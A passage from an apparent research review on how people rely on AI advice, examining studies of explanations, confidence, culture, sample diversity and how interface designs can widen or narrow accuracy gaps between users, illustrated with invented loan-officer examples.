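Afterwards, participants also reported whether they had come across each claim before. In 58% of cases they had no knowledge of the claim, in 25% they had come across only something similar, and in 2.5% they were confident that they had known the answer. Familiarity made no detectable difference to how often they followed the AI, but people with some knowledge of a claim drew on their own knowledge more. The researchers found only one other difference, in how useful the explanations seemed. Among people with no knowledge of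 a claim, those who saw the verdict explained rated the explanation 5.24 out of 7, against 4.60 for the restated verdict. Among people with at least limited knowledge, the ratings were 5.04 and 4.83. Only the first gap was significant, and the researchers don't report a test of whether the two gaps differ.

Having heard a claim is also different from having an opinion about its subject. Someone who dislikes wind power may welcome an explanation that supports the windmill claim even if they have never heard the claim before. Warren and colleagues told participants to set their opinions aside. This makes sense for a study of fact-checking, but it means the study provides little evidence about whether explanations confirm people's views of the subject.

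### Trust as a result of the explanation

Explanations may also change how much people trust a system, so trust in a particular system is a poor substitute for a prior attitude. Matschak, Nastjuk and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Unveiling the hidden layer* (*Decision Support Systems*) with 200 people who judged whether used cars cost more than $15,000. Participants gave an answer and then saw the AI's, and about half also saw a chart of SHAP feature weights. The AI was normally right 98% of the time, but the researchers altered some of the car data so that it was right on only half of the study's twelve cars.

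The researchers counted how often people gave up a right answer for wrong advice (harmful switches) or a wrong answer for right advice (helpful switches). After the twelve cars, participants rated how transparent and competent the AI seemed and how responsible they thought it was for the outcome.

Matschak and colleagues propose that explanations have two opposing effects. Explanations make the AI seem transparent, which helps people resist bad advice. But seeming transparent also makes the AI seem competent and responsible for the decision, so people check it less. In their statistical model, perceived transparency was directly linked to fewer harmful switches (−0.255) but indirectly linked, through trust and responsibility, to more (+0.428). The net link was to more harmful switches (+0.173).

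Random assignment supports only the first step in this chain, that people who saw the chart rated the AI as more transparent. They trusted it hardly more, with a correlation of 0.097 between seeing the chart and trusting the AI. The published correlations imply that they made about 0.29 more harmful switches per person over the twelve cars, roughly 1.5 standard errors from zero, and 0.08 more helpful ones. The experiment therefore doesn't establish that explanations made anyone's decisions worse.

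The links after perceived transparency are all correlations. Participants rated transparency, trust and responsibility in a single survey after making their decisions, so someone who had often switched to the AI's answer might have rated the AI as competent to justify switching. The three ratings also correlate strongly with each other (0.63 to 0.77), which makes their effects hard to separate. Without adjustment, people who found the AI more transparent made harmful switches slightly more often. They made fewer only when the model compared people with equal trust and equal views of responsibility.

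The researchers also conclude that these attitudes affect harmful switches but not helpful ones. This conclusion again rests on comparing significance levels, since trust and responsibility significantly predicted only harmful switches. The total effect of perceived transparency was almost the same for both, at 0.173 for harmful switches and 0.174 for helpful ones. This suggests that people who found the AI transparent followed it more, whether it was right or wrong.

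### Confidence in one's own answer

Confidence is easier than trust to measure at the right time, because a researcher can ask about it before showing any advice. A person's confidence also varies from case to case. The loan officer may be sure about the nurse and unsure about the baker, while her attitude to AI stays the same.

*Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* reports an experiment in which 27 master's students solved visual puzzles by choosing the missing panel of a pattern. They first gave an answer and rated their confidence from 1 to 5. They then saw the AI's answer, and finally an explanation, either a written rationale or a heat map. They could change their answer after each stage.

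The analysis covered 206 cases in which the student and the AI disagreed. Students adopted the AI's answer in 82% of cases at the lowest level of confidence and in 36% at the highest. Each extra point of confidence cut the odds of adopting the AI's answer (the chance of adopting it divided by the chance of not adopting it) by about 42% (95% confidence interval 25% to 55%). Starting from 82%, one more point of confidence reduces the share to about 72%, a fall of about 10 percentage points, not 42.

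This pattern is sensible if confident students are usually right, and harmful if they aren't. The researchers make the same point and don't claim that confident students relied on the AI more appropriately. They looked for the link after collecting the data. Their analysis accounts for each student contributing several answers, but it doesn't separate differences between students from differences between one student's answers. Some students may have ignored the AI and given high ratings throughout.

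The students rated their confidence before seeing any explanation, and the 42% describes their response to the advice alone, so it can't show whether confidence changes the benefit of explanations. The researchers found no sign that the link between confidence and following the advice differed between written rationales and heat maps (p = 0.82), but that test only compares two types of explanation. A test of the benefit would compare the same student's answers before and after the explanation at each level of confidence.

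On average, the explanations did not make students more accurate, so there was little benefit for confidence to affect. When the AI was wrong, they were right in 33.7% of cases both before and after the explanation. When it was right, their accuracy fell slightly, from 64.8% to 62.0%. But the explanations raised their average confidence from 3.61 to 3.81 (p = 0.01). In a job that involves a series of decisions, this added confidence could make a person less willing to take a colleague's advice or look at the file again.

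The expert quiz teams described earlier showed the same resistance, missing good advice far more often when they were confident. Self-perceived expertise probably has a similar effect, but it concerns skill in general, and an expert can still feel unsure about a particular case.

### How intuition decides who reads the explanation

Confidence may affect both whether people read an explanation and how they use it. In *Understanding the Role of Human Intuition on Reliance in Human-AI Decision-Making*, Chen, Liao and colleagues (2023) had 26 people think aloud while they used an AI's predictions. Half judged from a profile whether someone earned more than $50,000, and the others guessed people's professions from short biographies.

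People with a strong first impression paid little attention to the AI. One participant who knew something about truck driving thought the AI had underestimated a driver's pay and said they would ignore the prediction. When a strong impression agreed with the AI's answer, people decided quickly and sometimes didn't look at the explanation. Those who admitted to a weak impression studied the explanation more closely to try to find out whether the AI was right. If they found nothing wrong or couldn't make sense of it, they tended to accept the AI's answer.

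People therefore read explanations most carefully on the cases they know least about, where they are also least able to notice a fault. They pay attention to cases they can neither decide nor check, as well as to those they can check. When they are confident but wrong, they don't read the explanation, especially if the AI makes the same mistake. This is a kind of confirmation bias, but it happens because people skip the explanation, without needing to twist it to fit their views.

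The experiment in *When Modalities (Dis)Agree*, described earlier, found no evidence that explanations helped people tell good advice from bad. Designers often hope they will because, as the paper explains, a written rationale should let people judge the AI's logic instead of accepting or rejecting its advice according to how well it fits their intuition.

When Chen's participants did read an explanation, they compared it with their own beliefs about what mattered. Some objected that the model gave too little weight to age, or that it had picked up the word "university" in a biography but missed "adjunct". Others changed their minds, including one who saw that the AI had predicted "professor" while highlighting medical words, realised that the person could be a professor of medicine, and accepted the prediction. Someone who is ready to find an interpretation that fits can accept a wrong prediction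 in the same way.

The form of the explanation also seemed to affect the strength of people's own impressions. Participants reported weak impressions more often when they saw feature weights than when they saw similar past cases. In the biographies, the weights appeared as coloured highlights on the text, and one participant complained that these made them "think less". With past cases, people could read the new case and form an opinion before looking at the explanation. An explanation can therefore lower a person's confidence in her own judgement by interfering with how she forms it.

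This may help explain why feature weights led to overreliance in the study, while past cases reduced it and helped people do better than either they or the AI did alone. The past cases also showed the AI's predictions and the true answers, so participants could see when the AI had been wrong about someone similar. But each person judged only eight cases with each type of explanation, and the researchers describe the comparison as exploratory. They compared the explanations with each other and with people's unaided answers, but not with the AI's advice alone, so the study can't isolate what the past cases added.

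## Who takes part in the studies

Most of the evidence on who benefits comes from people who were easy to recruit. Many did short paid tasks on websites such as Amazon Mechanical Turk and Prolific, and others were students or members of a single profession. These people probably vary less in numeracy or AI literacy than the whole population that now gets advice from AI, and a cue that helps them may work differently for other people.

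### Paid by the task

On these websites, a researcher posts a task with a fee, and people who meet the conditions sign up. Participants need an account, some computer skills and usually good English. The house-price experiment in *Improving understanding and trust in AI* is typical. Its 236 participants came from MTurk and had to be fluent in English, and all but three had education beyond high school.

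Each participant received £1.50 for an experiment that took between 16 and 30 minutes, or between £5.63 and £3.00 an hour. Participants also had a chance of winning a £50 gift card, which rose with performance and encouraged them to take care. But because the fee was flat, people could earn more per hour by reading less, and the researchers acknowledge that online participants may lack the motivation for a demanding task.

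A narrow sample also makes moderators harder to find. Every participant in the study by Ma and colleagues had at least a bachelor's degree, for example. If participants vary half as much in numeracy as the wider population, detecting whether numeracy changes a cue's effect takes about four times as many participants.

### Two reviews of the samples

Peters and Carman (2024), in *Cultural Bias in Explainable AI Research*, reviewed 206 studies from 2012 to July 2022 that asked people about AI explanations. Sixty of the studies used MTurk, where about 80% of workers are American according to research they cite, and 19 used Prolific. In 99 studies, the authors did not report which country or region the participants came from. Peters and Carman sorted the other 107 by whether the samples were WEIRD, meaning from Western, educated, industrialised, rich and democratic societies. They also recorded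 whether the authors generalised beyond the people they had studied:

| Sample | Studies | Authors generalised |
|---|---|---|
| Only WEIRD | 87 | 63 |
| Only non-WEIRD | 9 | 5 |
| Both | 11 | 7 |
| Total | 107 | 75 |

Of the 107 studies with a known location, 81% had only WEIRD participants, although WEIRD societies have about 12% of the world's population. The location of the other 99 is unknown, so the share across all 206 studies could be anywhere from 42%, if none of those 99 had only WEIRD participants, to 90%, if all of them did.

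The authors generalised in 70% of the 107 studies, but Peters and Carman counted any study with even one sentence such as "users prefer X", even if the authors were more careful elsewhere. Peters and Carman accept that such a claim can be justified, but they object that in 193 of the 206 papers the authors gave no sign of having considered whether culture might matter. They also checked 34 literature reviews of the field and found the same kind of generalisation in 28.

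*Relying on the Unreliable* (2024), a study of how people respond to confident and hesitant wording, notes that all its participants were in the United States and that people elsewhere might respond differently.

Peters and Carman (2023), in *Unjustified Sample Sizes and Generalizations in Explainable AI Research*, examined 220 studies. These came from the same literature search, so the two reviews overlap heavily and don't independently confirm each other. In 194 studies (88%), the researchers gave no reason for the number of participants, and in 150 (68%) they generalised broadly. Of the 126 purely quantitative studies, 111 reported no power analysis, the calculation of how many people a study needs.

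Peters and Carman's review also found no evidence, in 107 of the 152 studies of lay users, that the researchers had asked about technical background. Some of these "lay users" may have been programmers. Ehsan and colleagues found that people with AI training judged the robots' explanations differently from people without it. An average reported for lay people may therefore combine two groups.

Peters and Carman also found no evidence that papers with broader conclusions had larger samples, but this result is fragile. The difference was close to significant (p = 0.061) and became significant when they left out papers that had not yet passed peer review (p = 0.027). But larger samples wouldn't solve the problem of who takes part, because 2,000 people from one website may be no more representative than 200.

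Both reviews cover only papers in English, so they could have missed relevant work in Chinese. The search also ended months before the release of ChatGPT, so the figures may not describe recent studies.

### How culture could change a cue's effect

People in one country may follow a computer's advice more than people in another, but culture moderates the effect of a cue only if it changes how people respond to that cue.

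Peters and Carman think that participants' culture could affect a study's results, because people from different cultures tend to explain behaviour differently. In psychological studies, American participants tended to explain behaviour by internal causes, such as beliefs or character. Participants in India, Korea, Saudi Arabia and China referred more to external causes, such as social roles or economic circumstances. For example, one observer may attribute a bank robbery to the robber's character, while another attributes it to his poverty.

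Most AI explanations resemble the first kind. In 183 of the 206 studies, researchers tested explanations that refer to factors inside the model, such as feature weights, and some displays even say that the AI "thinks" or "knows" something. Only seven studies considered external factors such as social rules or functions, and none compared how people respond to the two kinds. Peters and Carman list other differences that could matter:

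| Reported difference | Countries or regions compared | Design choice it might affect |
|---|---|---|
| Malaysians preferred more detailed explanations of unclear situations | Malaysia and the US | Length of the explanation |
| Koreans wanted more context when explaining behaviour | Korea and the US | How many factors to show |
| East Asians grouped objects more by similarity, and Westerners more by rules | East Asia and the West | Similar past cases or if-then rules |
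| East Asians preferred indirect advice | Countries such as Japan and China, and countries such as the US and Germany | Wording of the advice |

Some of these could affect people's decisions as well as their satisfaction. A loan officer who naturally compares cases may spot a mistake more easily from similar past applications than from an if-then rule. Wording is less likely to help people spot mistakes. An officer who finds an explanation more natural may accept both right and wrong advice more often.

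However, the psychological studies are mostly about how people explain each other's behaviour, and people may not expect the same kind of explanation from software. Peters and Carman acknowledge that nobody had tested this. Results from a test using their own examples would be hard to interpret, because their external versions change the information as well as the wording. One drops the AI's confidence, and another adds a fact about other users. They also warn against stereotypes, since people within a country differ widely.

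If the effect does differ, a mostly American sample can hide it. Suppose an explanation raises accuracy by 4 points among Americans and lowers it by 4 among everyone else. With 80% Americans, the average gain is

0.8 × 4 − 0.2 × 4 = 2.4 points,

which looks like a modest benefit for everybody.

### Hesitant answers in English and Japanese

In *Humans overrely on overconfident language models, across languages*, Rathi, Jurafsky and Zhou (2025) studied how bilingual people respond to an AI's verbal expressions of confidence. They recruited 45 speakers each of French, German and Japanese, all with advanced English. Each person answered 30 difficult geography questions in English and 30 in their other language. Participants saw only the opening words of an AI's answer, such as "I think it's...", and chose whether to rely on it or look the answer up.

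People relied on confidently worded answers 66% of the time in English, 55% in French, 62% in German and 79% in Japanese. The Japanese speakers also relied more on hesitant answers in Japanese than in English. Rathi and colleagues suggest that Japanese speakers hedge so often that readers give less weight to a phrase like "I think".

Because the same people answered in both languages, their education or attitude to AI can't explain the difference. The Japanese speakers also relied more on confident answers, so the gap between confident and hesitant answers could be the same in both languages. Rathi and colleagues compared the languages separately for each kind of wording and didn't compare the gaps, so their results don't show that hesitant wording has a weaker effect in Japanese.

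They also estimated how often people would rely on a wrong answer from GPT-4o, a language model released in 2024, when it sounded sure. They multiplied the rate of reliance by the share of confident answers that were wrong:

- **English:** 0.663 × 11.3% = 7.5%
- **Japanese:** 0.789 × 14.9% = 11.7%

The risk of relying on a confident but wrong answer is nearly 1.6 times as high in Japanese as in English, mostly because the model's confident answers were wrong 1.32 times as often in Japanese. People also relied on confident answers 1.19 times as often in Japanese. The English figure averages over all three groups of bilinguals, so the comparison is not purely between the same people's answers in two languages.

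The experiment measured reliance, not the accuracy of people's decisions. Bilingual people with advanced English who work on Prolific may respond differently from people who speak only Japanese. The experiment also compared languages, which are only one part of culture.

*AI-Generated Email Drafts Shift Culturally Distinctive Communication Styles in Professional Email* (2026) compares two countries, though it studies AI-written emails instead of explanations. Japanese participants kept more of an AI draft when it matched the indirect style associated with Japan, with a reliance score of 0.904 against 0.869 for a direct draft. Americans kept slightly more of the direct draft, but not significantly (0.945 against 0.937). These separate tests don't compare the two countries directly, and the Americans' scores were already close to the maximum. Keeping more of a draft also doesn't mean the email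 is better.

### Health workers in rural India

Field work reaches people whom online recruitment misses. For *If it is easy to understand, then it will have value* (2024), Okolo, Agarwal and colleagues interviewed 35 community health workers in Uttar Pradesh, in northern India. These workers have a few weeks of medical training and visit families at home to give basic care and advice. All were women, aged 30 to 54, with an average of 14 years in the job. None used a computer, 28 had at most a high-school education, and most had never heard of AI.

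The researchers gave each worker a tablet with a mock-up of an app for diagnosing jaundice in newborns. The worker photographed a doll coloured yellow, and the app showed a severity chosen in advance. It then explained the result with simplified versions of LIME and SHAP, which marked the areas of the body that had supposedly affected the result most. The researchers had already replaced the usual red, because public health messages in the region use red for danger.

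All the workers struggled with the explanations. They mostly thought the marked areas were the parts of the baby with jaundice, although they knew that jaundice affects the whole body. Some thought the images for severe, moderate and mild jaundice showed one baby getting sicker. They also treated the app like a thermometer, and one said that "a machine can never be wrong". When an explanation contradicted what they knew, they doubted themselves instead of the app.

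They still wanted explanations. They hoped to learn from them and use them to persuade parents to take a diagnosis seriously, though one thought the app should include explanations only if the workers could understand them.

These interviews show how an explanation can fail, but not whether culture was the reason. The workers had little formal education and almost no experience of AI, and there was no comparison group in another country. People in Western studies have also mistaken feature weights for facts about the world. Education and AI literacy could therefore explain much of the result. The interviews can't show whether explanations made diagnoses worse, because the workers did not diagnose babies both with and without explanations.

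People's preferences can conflict with what helps them decide. In *Designing with Culture*, 61 community health workers in rural India compared chatbots that gave the same health information with four different appeals to social norms. They liked the narrative version most, but it encouraged them to rely on the chatbot uncritically.

*ASHABot* (2024) describes "explorable" explanations, a more promising design that lets Indian health workers compare what they expect the AI to do with what it actually does. According to its summary, this reduced overreliance. Reduced overreliance is closer to evidence of better decisions, but workers who rely less on AI may also reject more good advice.

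*We Are Tired of Explaining* (2026) cites an earlier study by Okolo and colleagues in which such workers were open to AI tools but often believed the tools' output could not be wrong. If people already accept nearly everything an AI tells them, explanations can help mainly by exposing mistakes, because there is little good advice left for them to accept.

### Men, women and age

In *Improving understanding and trust in AI*, 147 men and 89 women estimated house prices with an AI's help. The men's estimates were further from the true prices, and they chose to rely on the AI less often. The researchers interpret the larger errors as a sign that the men understood the model less well. The differences remained after the researchers controlled for education, age and experience with AI.

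Men may have made larger errors because they gave the AI's prediction less weight, even if they understood the model just as well. Participants generally made larger errors when they relied on themselves than when they followed the AI.

The researchers say the result raises questions about whether explanations work differently for men and women. But the gender difference they report is an average across four groups, including one that saw no explanation, and they don't report an interaction test. With about 22 women and 37 men in each group, the difference in benefit between men and women would have to be slightly more than one standard deviation for the study to have an 80% chance of detecting it.

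The cause of the average difference is also unclear. The researchers cite a study in which women reported more anxiety about AI, less positive attitudes to it and less knowledge of it than men. This would suggest that women rely on AI less, but they relied on it more. The researchers propose that anxious users might read explanations more carefully, but they didn't measure anxiety. An interaction test could partly check this idea. If careful reading were the reason, the gap between men and women should be larger among people who saw an explanation than among people who didn't.

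The study provides even less evidence about age. The researchers included it only as a control variable, which adjusts the average but doesn't show whether explanations help older people more or less. Participants were 34 on average, with a standard deviation of 7 years, so too few were near retirement age to learn much about that group. Cao and colleagues found that older participants switched to the AI's answer more often, but that was also an average across people with and without a confidence score. An experiment on content moderation did find an effect of age.

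### Are the mechanisms the same everywhere?

One reply to these concerns is that people everywhere use cues in the same way, because everyone has to notice, understand and check an explanation, and everyone prefers to avoid effort. Differences between countries might then reflect differences in education, numeracy or AI literacy, which researchers can measure directly. Consistent with this view, Indian health workers made a mistake that Western users also make, and people relied heavily on confident answers in all four languages.

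Even so, the same mechanism can produce different benefits in different countries. In the earlier example, an explanation that won over sceptics raised their accuracy by 7.5 points and did nothing for enthusiasts. If one country has many sceptics and another has few, researchers who studied only the first would correctly identify the mechanism but overestimate its average benefit in the second.

To test the reply, researchers could run the same experiment in many countries, randomly assigning people in each one to see advice with or without a cue. Some of the advice would have to be wrong, and researchers would measure how accurate people's decisions were, not how much they liked the explanation. Two countries would not be enough, because if an explanation worked better in the United States than in Japan, the reason could be culture, schooling, the translation or something else.

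Each sample would also need to include people without degrees, older people and people who rarely use computers. Peters and Carman recommend Prolific and LabintheWild over MTurk. Researchers built LabintheWild to reach a wider range of people, but neither site reaches people without internet access. Researchers would therefore also have to recruit in places such as the health centres where Okolo and colleagues held their interviews.

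Researchers would then need to measure the traits that "country" stands in for. Peters and Carman suggest recording nationality, ethnicity, country of residence and home language, and asking a few questions about cultural values. The experiment should also measure numeracy, AI literacy and education. If a difference between countries in the cue's effect disappears once the analysis lets the effect vary with these traits, that would support the view that the mechanisms are shared. If the difference remains, culture or something unmeasured is still influencing the effect.

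As with any interaction, ruling out a difference of even two points between countries would take thousands of participants.

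## When a design widens or narrows the gap between users

A design can raise everyone's accuracy and still widen the gap between users. Public-health researchers studied this problem, which they call intervention-generated inequality, years before anyone tested for it in AI advice. It occurs when an intervention helps the better-off group more, so the gap between groups grows.

Doctors recommend folic acid to women who are trying to conceive. A leaflet about it helps only women who read it, understand it, buy supplements and take them. If manufacturers add folic acid to all wheat flour, women only have to keep eating bread. Adams, Mytton and colleagues (2016), in *Why Are Some Population Interventions for Diet and Obesity More Equitable*, use this contrast to show how people drop out at each step. If a fifth of the women drop out at each step, 41% complete the leaflet's four steps, while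 80% complete the single step with the flour. People with more education, time and money find such steps easier, and small differences at each step can multiply into a large gap.

Lorenc, Petticrew and colleagues (2012), in *What types of interventions generate inequalities?*, looked for this pattern in 12 systematic reviews. Anti-smoking media campaigns widened the gap between better-off and worse-off people, while free folic acid supplements narrowed it in the one study available. But workplace smoking bans also widened the gap, although they don't require people to read or understand anything. Lorenc and colleagues call their conclusion tentative. Hayre, Canning and colleagues (2026), in *Public health policies and interventions to address health inequities in high-income countries*, examined 35 newer reviews. Welfare payments, housing support and legislation reduced inequality most consistently,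 while educational programmes and remote health care could increase it unless designers tailored them to disadvantaged people. Interventions that require little effort from people are therefore more likely to narrow the gap, but they don't always do so.

*mHealth Technology Design and Evaluation for Early Childhood Health Promotion* describes a model by Veinot and colleagues in which a gap between users can arise in access to an intervention, in uptake, in adherence or in effectiveness. For AI advice, access comes before any of the four steps from cue to decision. An officer whose branch doesn't have the software can't benefit from its explanations, even if she would have understood them well.

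In 2021, Buçinca and colleagues audited whether cognitive forcing in AI advice affects people differently depending on their need for cognition, or how much they enjoy thinking. They argued that researchers had begun to audit algorithms for unequal effects but had paid less attention to interface design. Earlier work had found that people who enjoy thinking benefit more from complex software, so Buçinca and colleagues treated them as the already privileged group.

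### The arithmetic of four steps

Suppose two loan officers, Ana and Ben, receive wrong advice with an explanation that would reveal the mistake. The invented numbers below show each officer's chance of completing each step, given that they completed the earlier ones.

| Step | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Attend to the explanation | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| Understand it | 0.8 | 0.6 |
| Check it | 0.7 | 0.5 |
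| Act on the result | 0.9 | 0.9 |
| All four | 0.45 | 0.14 |

The bank then rewrites the explanation in clearer language, which raises the chance of understanding it to 0.95 for Ana and 0.85 for Ben. Ana now corrects the mistake 54% of the time and Ben 19%. Ben's correction rate rose proportionally more than Ana's (42% versus 19%), but the gap between them grew from 32 to 35 percentage points.

Ben's understanding improved more than Ana's, but better understanding helps him only if he also attends, checks and acts. His chance of doing all three is 0.225, while Ana's is 0.567, so each point of extra understanding helps Ana about two and a half times as much. To stop the gap from growing, the new wording would have to raise Ben's chance of understanding to 0.98.

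If the bank instead keeps the old wording but gets both officers to look at the explanation every time, Ben gains far more than Ana, because she was already looking at most explanations.

| Design | Ana | Ben | Absolute gap | Ana's chance divided by Ben's |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original explanation | 45% | 14% | 32 points | 3.4 |
| Clearer wording | 54% | 19% | 35 points | 2.8 |
| Everyone attends | 50% | 27% | 23 points | 1.9 |
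| Both changes | 60% | 38% | 22 points | 1.6 |

Clearer wording widens the absolute gap between users when Ben often ignores the explanation, but narrows it slightly when he always looks at it. A designer who tested the wording alone might reject it for widening the gap, even though that problem disappears when another change gets Ben to always look.

Relative gaps also depend on whether the designer counts successes or missed mistakes. Clearer wording raises Ben's successes by a larger percentage than Ana's, but it cuts Ana's missed mistakes by 16% and Ben's by only 7%. Researchers should therefore publish each group's rates under each design so that readers can calculate either comparison.

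The gap in final accuracy is smaller, because the officers need to catch a mistake only when the AI is wrong. Suppose the AI is right 75% of the time and both officers follow all its advice except the mistakes they catch. With the original explanation, Ana is right in 86% of cases and Ben in 78%. If they had only the advice and always followed it, both would be right in 75%. The explanation helps both and opens a gap of eight points.

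Some users may ignore an explanation even when it is on the screen. Those who read it only because the design makes them may also understand less of it. If Ben's chance of understanding fell from 0.60 to 0.45 for this reason, he would correct 20% of mistakes, and the gap would be 30 points instead of 23.

### Do explanations help only people who already scrutinise advice?

One worry is that explanations help only people who would have questioned the advice anyway. If so, careful users would make better decisions with explanations than with advice alone, while other users would get no benefit or even be harmed.

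Some of the results described earlier fit this worry. HR managers who rated their AI literacy highly and people who scored high on need for cognition learned more from explanations, and lessons about machine learning reduced overreliance among good performers but not among poor ones. However, these results concern what people understood or learned, or the effects of lessons, so they don't show who makes better decisions when a system adds an explanation to its advice.

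Studies that come closer to measuring this benefit give the worry less support. In the exam experiment by Palod and colleagues, even people who said they couldn't solve a problem seemed to gain from an explanation, though the estimate is imprecise. In the X-ray study, non-specialists gained at least as much as radiologists on average. In the hard mazes, need for cognition made no detectable difference.

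Explanations seem to have helped some people who couldn't judge the advice on their own, so the benefit isn't limited to people who can. Careful users may still gain more than others, and these studies were too small to rule that out.

### Advice that replaces the user's judgement

Advice without an explanation or uncertainty cue can help weaker performers because they can follow it without judging it. In another invented example, a novice is right 55% of the time alone and an expert 80%. If both always follow an AI that is right 75% of the time, the gap disappears because the novice gains 20 points and the expert loses five.

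Language models can do even more of a person's work, since they can write the whole answer. The experiment in *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps*, described earlier, had 1,174 adults in Argentina reply to an email from an imaginary boss about a business problem. The more-educated group's overall score was 0.55 standard deviations higher than the less-educated group's without the AI assistant, and 0.14 higher with it.

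The researchers attribute the narrower gap to the assistant, which supplied skills that the less-educated group had less of. Among people who used it, 64% of final answers included a full copy of AI-generated text, and less-educated users were 10 percentage points more likely to copy this way.

Everyone then answered questions about the same problem without the assistant. Among people who had been given the assistant, the less-educated group trailed by 0.20 standard deviations, compared with 0.30 among those who hadn't. These gaps don't differ significantly (p = 0.40), so the experiment doesn't show that access to AI narrowed the gap in what people could do alone. Among people who had asked for a lot of help, those who also spent more time on the task did much better on these questions. But they chose how long to spend, so they may simply have been more motivated.

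Other studies differ on who gains from AI help. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* describes a 2025 study of 5,172 customer-support agents in which an AI assistant raised the productivity of novice and lower-skilled agents by 30% to 34% and had little effect on the most experienced. A 2026 study of more than 160,000 software developers instead found gains mainly among experienced developers. In a field experiment with Kenyan entrepreneurs, AI business advice helped those who had been doing well and harmed those who had been doing badly.

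A model in *Young Workers in Jobs Exposed to Generative Artificial Intelligence* (2026) may explain the disagreement. In this model, AI gives everyone a common baseline on tasks it does well, so differences between workers shrink. On tasks beyond its competence, workers have to recognise its limits, and stronger workers can gain more. The effect on an occupation therefore depends on its mix of tasks. The Kenyan result would fit this model if owners had to judge which suggestions suited their business.

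The model measures differences between workers by the coefficient of variation, which is the spread of output divided by its average. This ratio can fall while the absolute gap stays the same. If two workers produce 40 and 60 units and AI adds 20 to each, they still differ by 20 units, but the weaker worker's output rises from 67% to 75% of the stronger worker's.

None of these studies tested explanations or confidence displays. But together with the example of Ana and Ben, they suggest that an explanation can reopen a gap between users that advice alone had closed, because it gives them something to judge.

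### What designers can change

Before making explanations easier for everyone, designers need to know whether weaker users don't look at them or don't understand them, because clearer wording does little for a user who never looks. Recording whether people open an explanation and asking them a factual question about it would show which problem they have.

Cognitive forcing adds effort, so Buçinca and colleagues suggest using it only in the small share of cases where it is likely to improve the decision considerably. Their averages allow a rough estimate of which cases those are. In the meal experiment, forcing gained about 19 points of accuracy when the AI was wrong and cost about five when it was right. If the AI has a chance p of being right on a case, forcing pays when

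19(1 − p) > 5p,

which means when p is below about 79%. At 60%, forcing would gain 4.6 points, and at 95% it would cost 3.8. This rule needs calibrated confidence scores and assumes that forcing has the same effect at every level of confidence. It also leaves users unprotected on the cases where the AI is confident and wrong.

Software can also do some of the checking for users who wouldn't do it themselves. In the earlier loan example, a program could compare the dates of the late payments with the date when the bank changed its payment system, and warn officers who don't remember the change. If the warning raised both attending and checking to 1.0, Ana would correct 72% of these mistakes and Ben 54%. But the program would catch only the kinds of mistake its designers anticipated, and officers might assume that advice without a warning is sound. They might also ignore the warning, as some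 people ignored both estimates in the study by Ma and colleagues.

Training requires the most effort from users, so it could easily widen the gap, as the lessons about machine learning may have done. In a study included in the overview by Lorenc and colleagues, a national folic acid campaign widened the gap between better-off and worse-off people, but the campaign with an added targeted component did not. To avoid widening the gap, an employer could likewise train everyone to the same standard instead of for the same number of hours.

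### Raising everyone or closing the gap

A bank may object that it wants better decisions and doesn't care whether Ana or Ben improves more. The objection is strong when the alternative is to change nothing. Clearer wording widens the gap between Ana and Ben, but it also raises the share of mistakes Ben corrects from 14% to 19%, so rejecting it would help neither him nor his customers.

The case for a design that widens the gap is weaker when the bank can choose between two improvements. Getting everyone to attend is better for Ben than clearer wording (27% against 19%) and slightly worse for Ana (50% against 54%). If half of the officers are like Ben and half like Ana, it also gives the higher average. Clearer wording gives the higher average only if more than about 69% of officers are like Ana, and the bank then has to decide how much Ben's extra mistakes matter.

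Those mistakes fall on loan applicants, who usually don't choose their officer. Gaps can also matter in themselves when users compete, as when job seekers use AI to write applications for the same job. A design that makes one group worse off needs a stronger justification than one that helps two groups unequally, even if the average gain is the same.

### Auditing a design

Weighing these trade-offs requires results for each group, which even public-health researchers often lack. Only 20 of the 60 systematic reviews in *Which public health interventions are effective in reducing morbidity* reported effectiveness across different groups. Hayre and colleagues excluded 81 of the 219 articles they read in full because the articles didn't report outcomes related to inequality.

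*Development and application of the Demands for Population Health Interventions (Depth) framework* sorts public-health measures by how much action they require from people. A designer could audit an interface in a similar way before anyone uses it, by listing the clicks, reading and calculation each cue requires and then choosing the user characteristics most likely to matter. For a confidence score, numeracy is an obvious candidate.

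The invented audit below covers 400 people who took a numeracy test beforehand. The AI is right 75% of the time, and a randomly chosen half of the people see a confidence score.

| | High numeracy | Low numeracy |
|---|---|---|
| People | 200 | 200 |
| Right advice followed, without and with the score | 90% → 92% | 88% → 90% |
| Wrong advice rejected, without and with the score | 42% → 56% | 24% → 14% |
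| Accuracy, without and with the score | 78% → 83% | 72% → 71% |
| Benefit | +5 points | −1 point |

The score's average benefit is two points, but it doubled the gap in accuracy between highly and less numerate people from 6 to 12 points. It helped highly numerate people reject wrong advice, while less numerate people accepted more of it. The audit needs accuracy figures for advice without the score to show that the gap widened. Lorenc and colleagues make the same point about health, where an unequal effect creates an inequality only if the group that gains less wasn't already ahead.

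The audit should also report how many people in each group gave up or stopped using the system, because averaging over only those who remain can hide a design's failures. *Does generative AI narrow education-based productivity gaps* reports that requiring a personal computer made it slightly harder to recruit less-educated people. Among participants given the assistant, 81% of the less-educated and 86% of the more-educated used it.

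If individual accuracy has a standard deviation of 10 points, the six-point difference in benefit has a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 10 points. The one-point loss among less numerate people could easily be due to chance, so the audit shows that the score helped them less, but not that it harmed them.

Lorenc and colleagues recommend reporting every planned comparison between groups, whether or not it is significant. A design audit should also report each comparison's confidence interval, because an audit of this size would miss a true two-point difference about five times out of six.

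## Adapting explanations to the individual user

An adaptive system gives different users different explanations, or changes a user's explanations over time. In the audit of 400 people, a confidence score raised accuracy by five points among highly numerate people and seemed to lower it by one point among less numerate people. The designer could therefore try showing the score only to people who gain from it.

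Suppose a bank wants to find out which of its loan officers skip explanations and open the explanation automatically for them. Ben fills in a questionnaire, and the system estimates a 60% chance that he is a skipper. Its rule is to open the explanation for anyone above 50%, so it does this on his next case. Ben closes the window after two seconds. If skippers do that 80% of the time and other officers 30% of the time, the system's estimate rises to

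(0.6 × 0.8) / (0.6 × 0.8 + 0.4 × 0.3) = 80%.

If Ben then reads the next explanation to the end, the estimate falls to 53%. The system estimates a characteristic, chooses a design, shows it, observes what the user does and updates its estimate. An error at any step can lead it to give Ben the wrong design.

Adaptive systems differ mainly in what they estimate:

| The system adapts to | Example | What it needs |
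|---|---|---|
| A stable trait | Need for cognition or numeracy | A questionnaire or test, and evidence that the trait predicts who benefits |
| Measured reliance | How often the user follows wrong advice | A record of past decisions and their correct answers |
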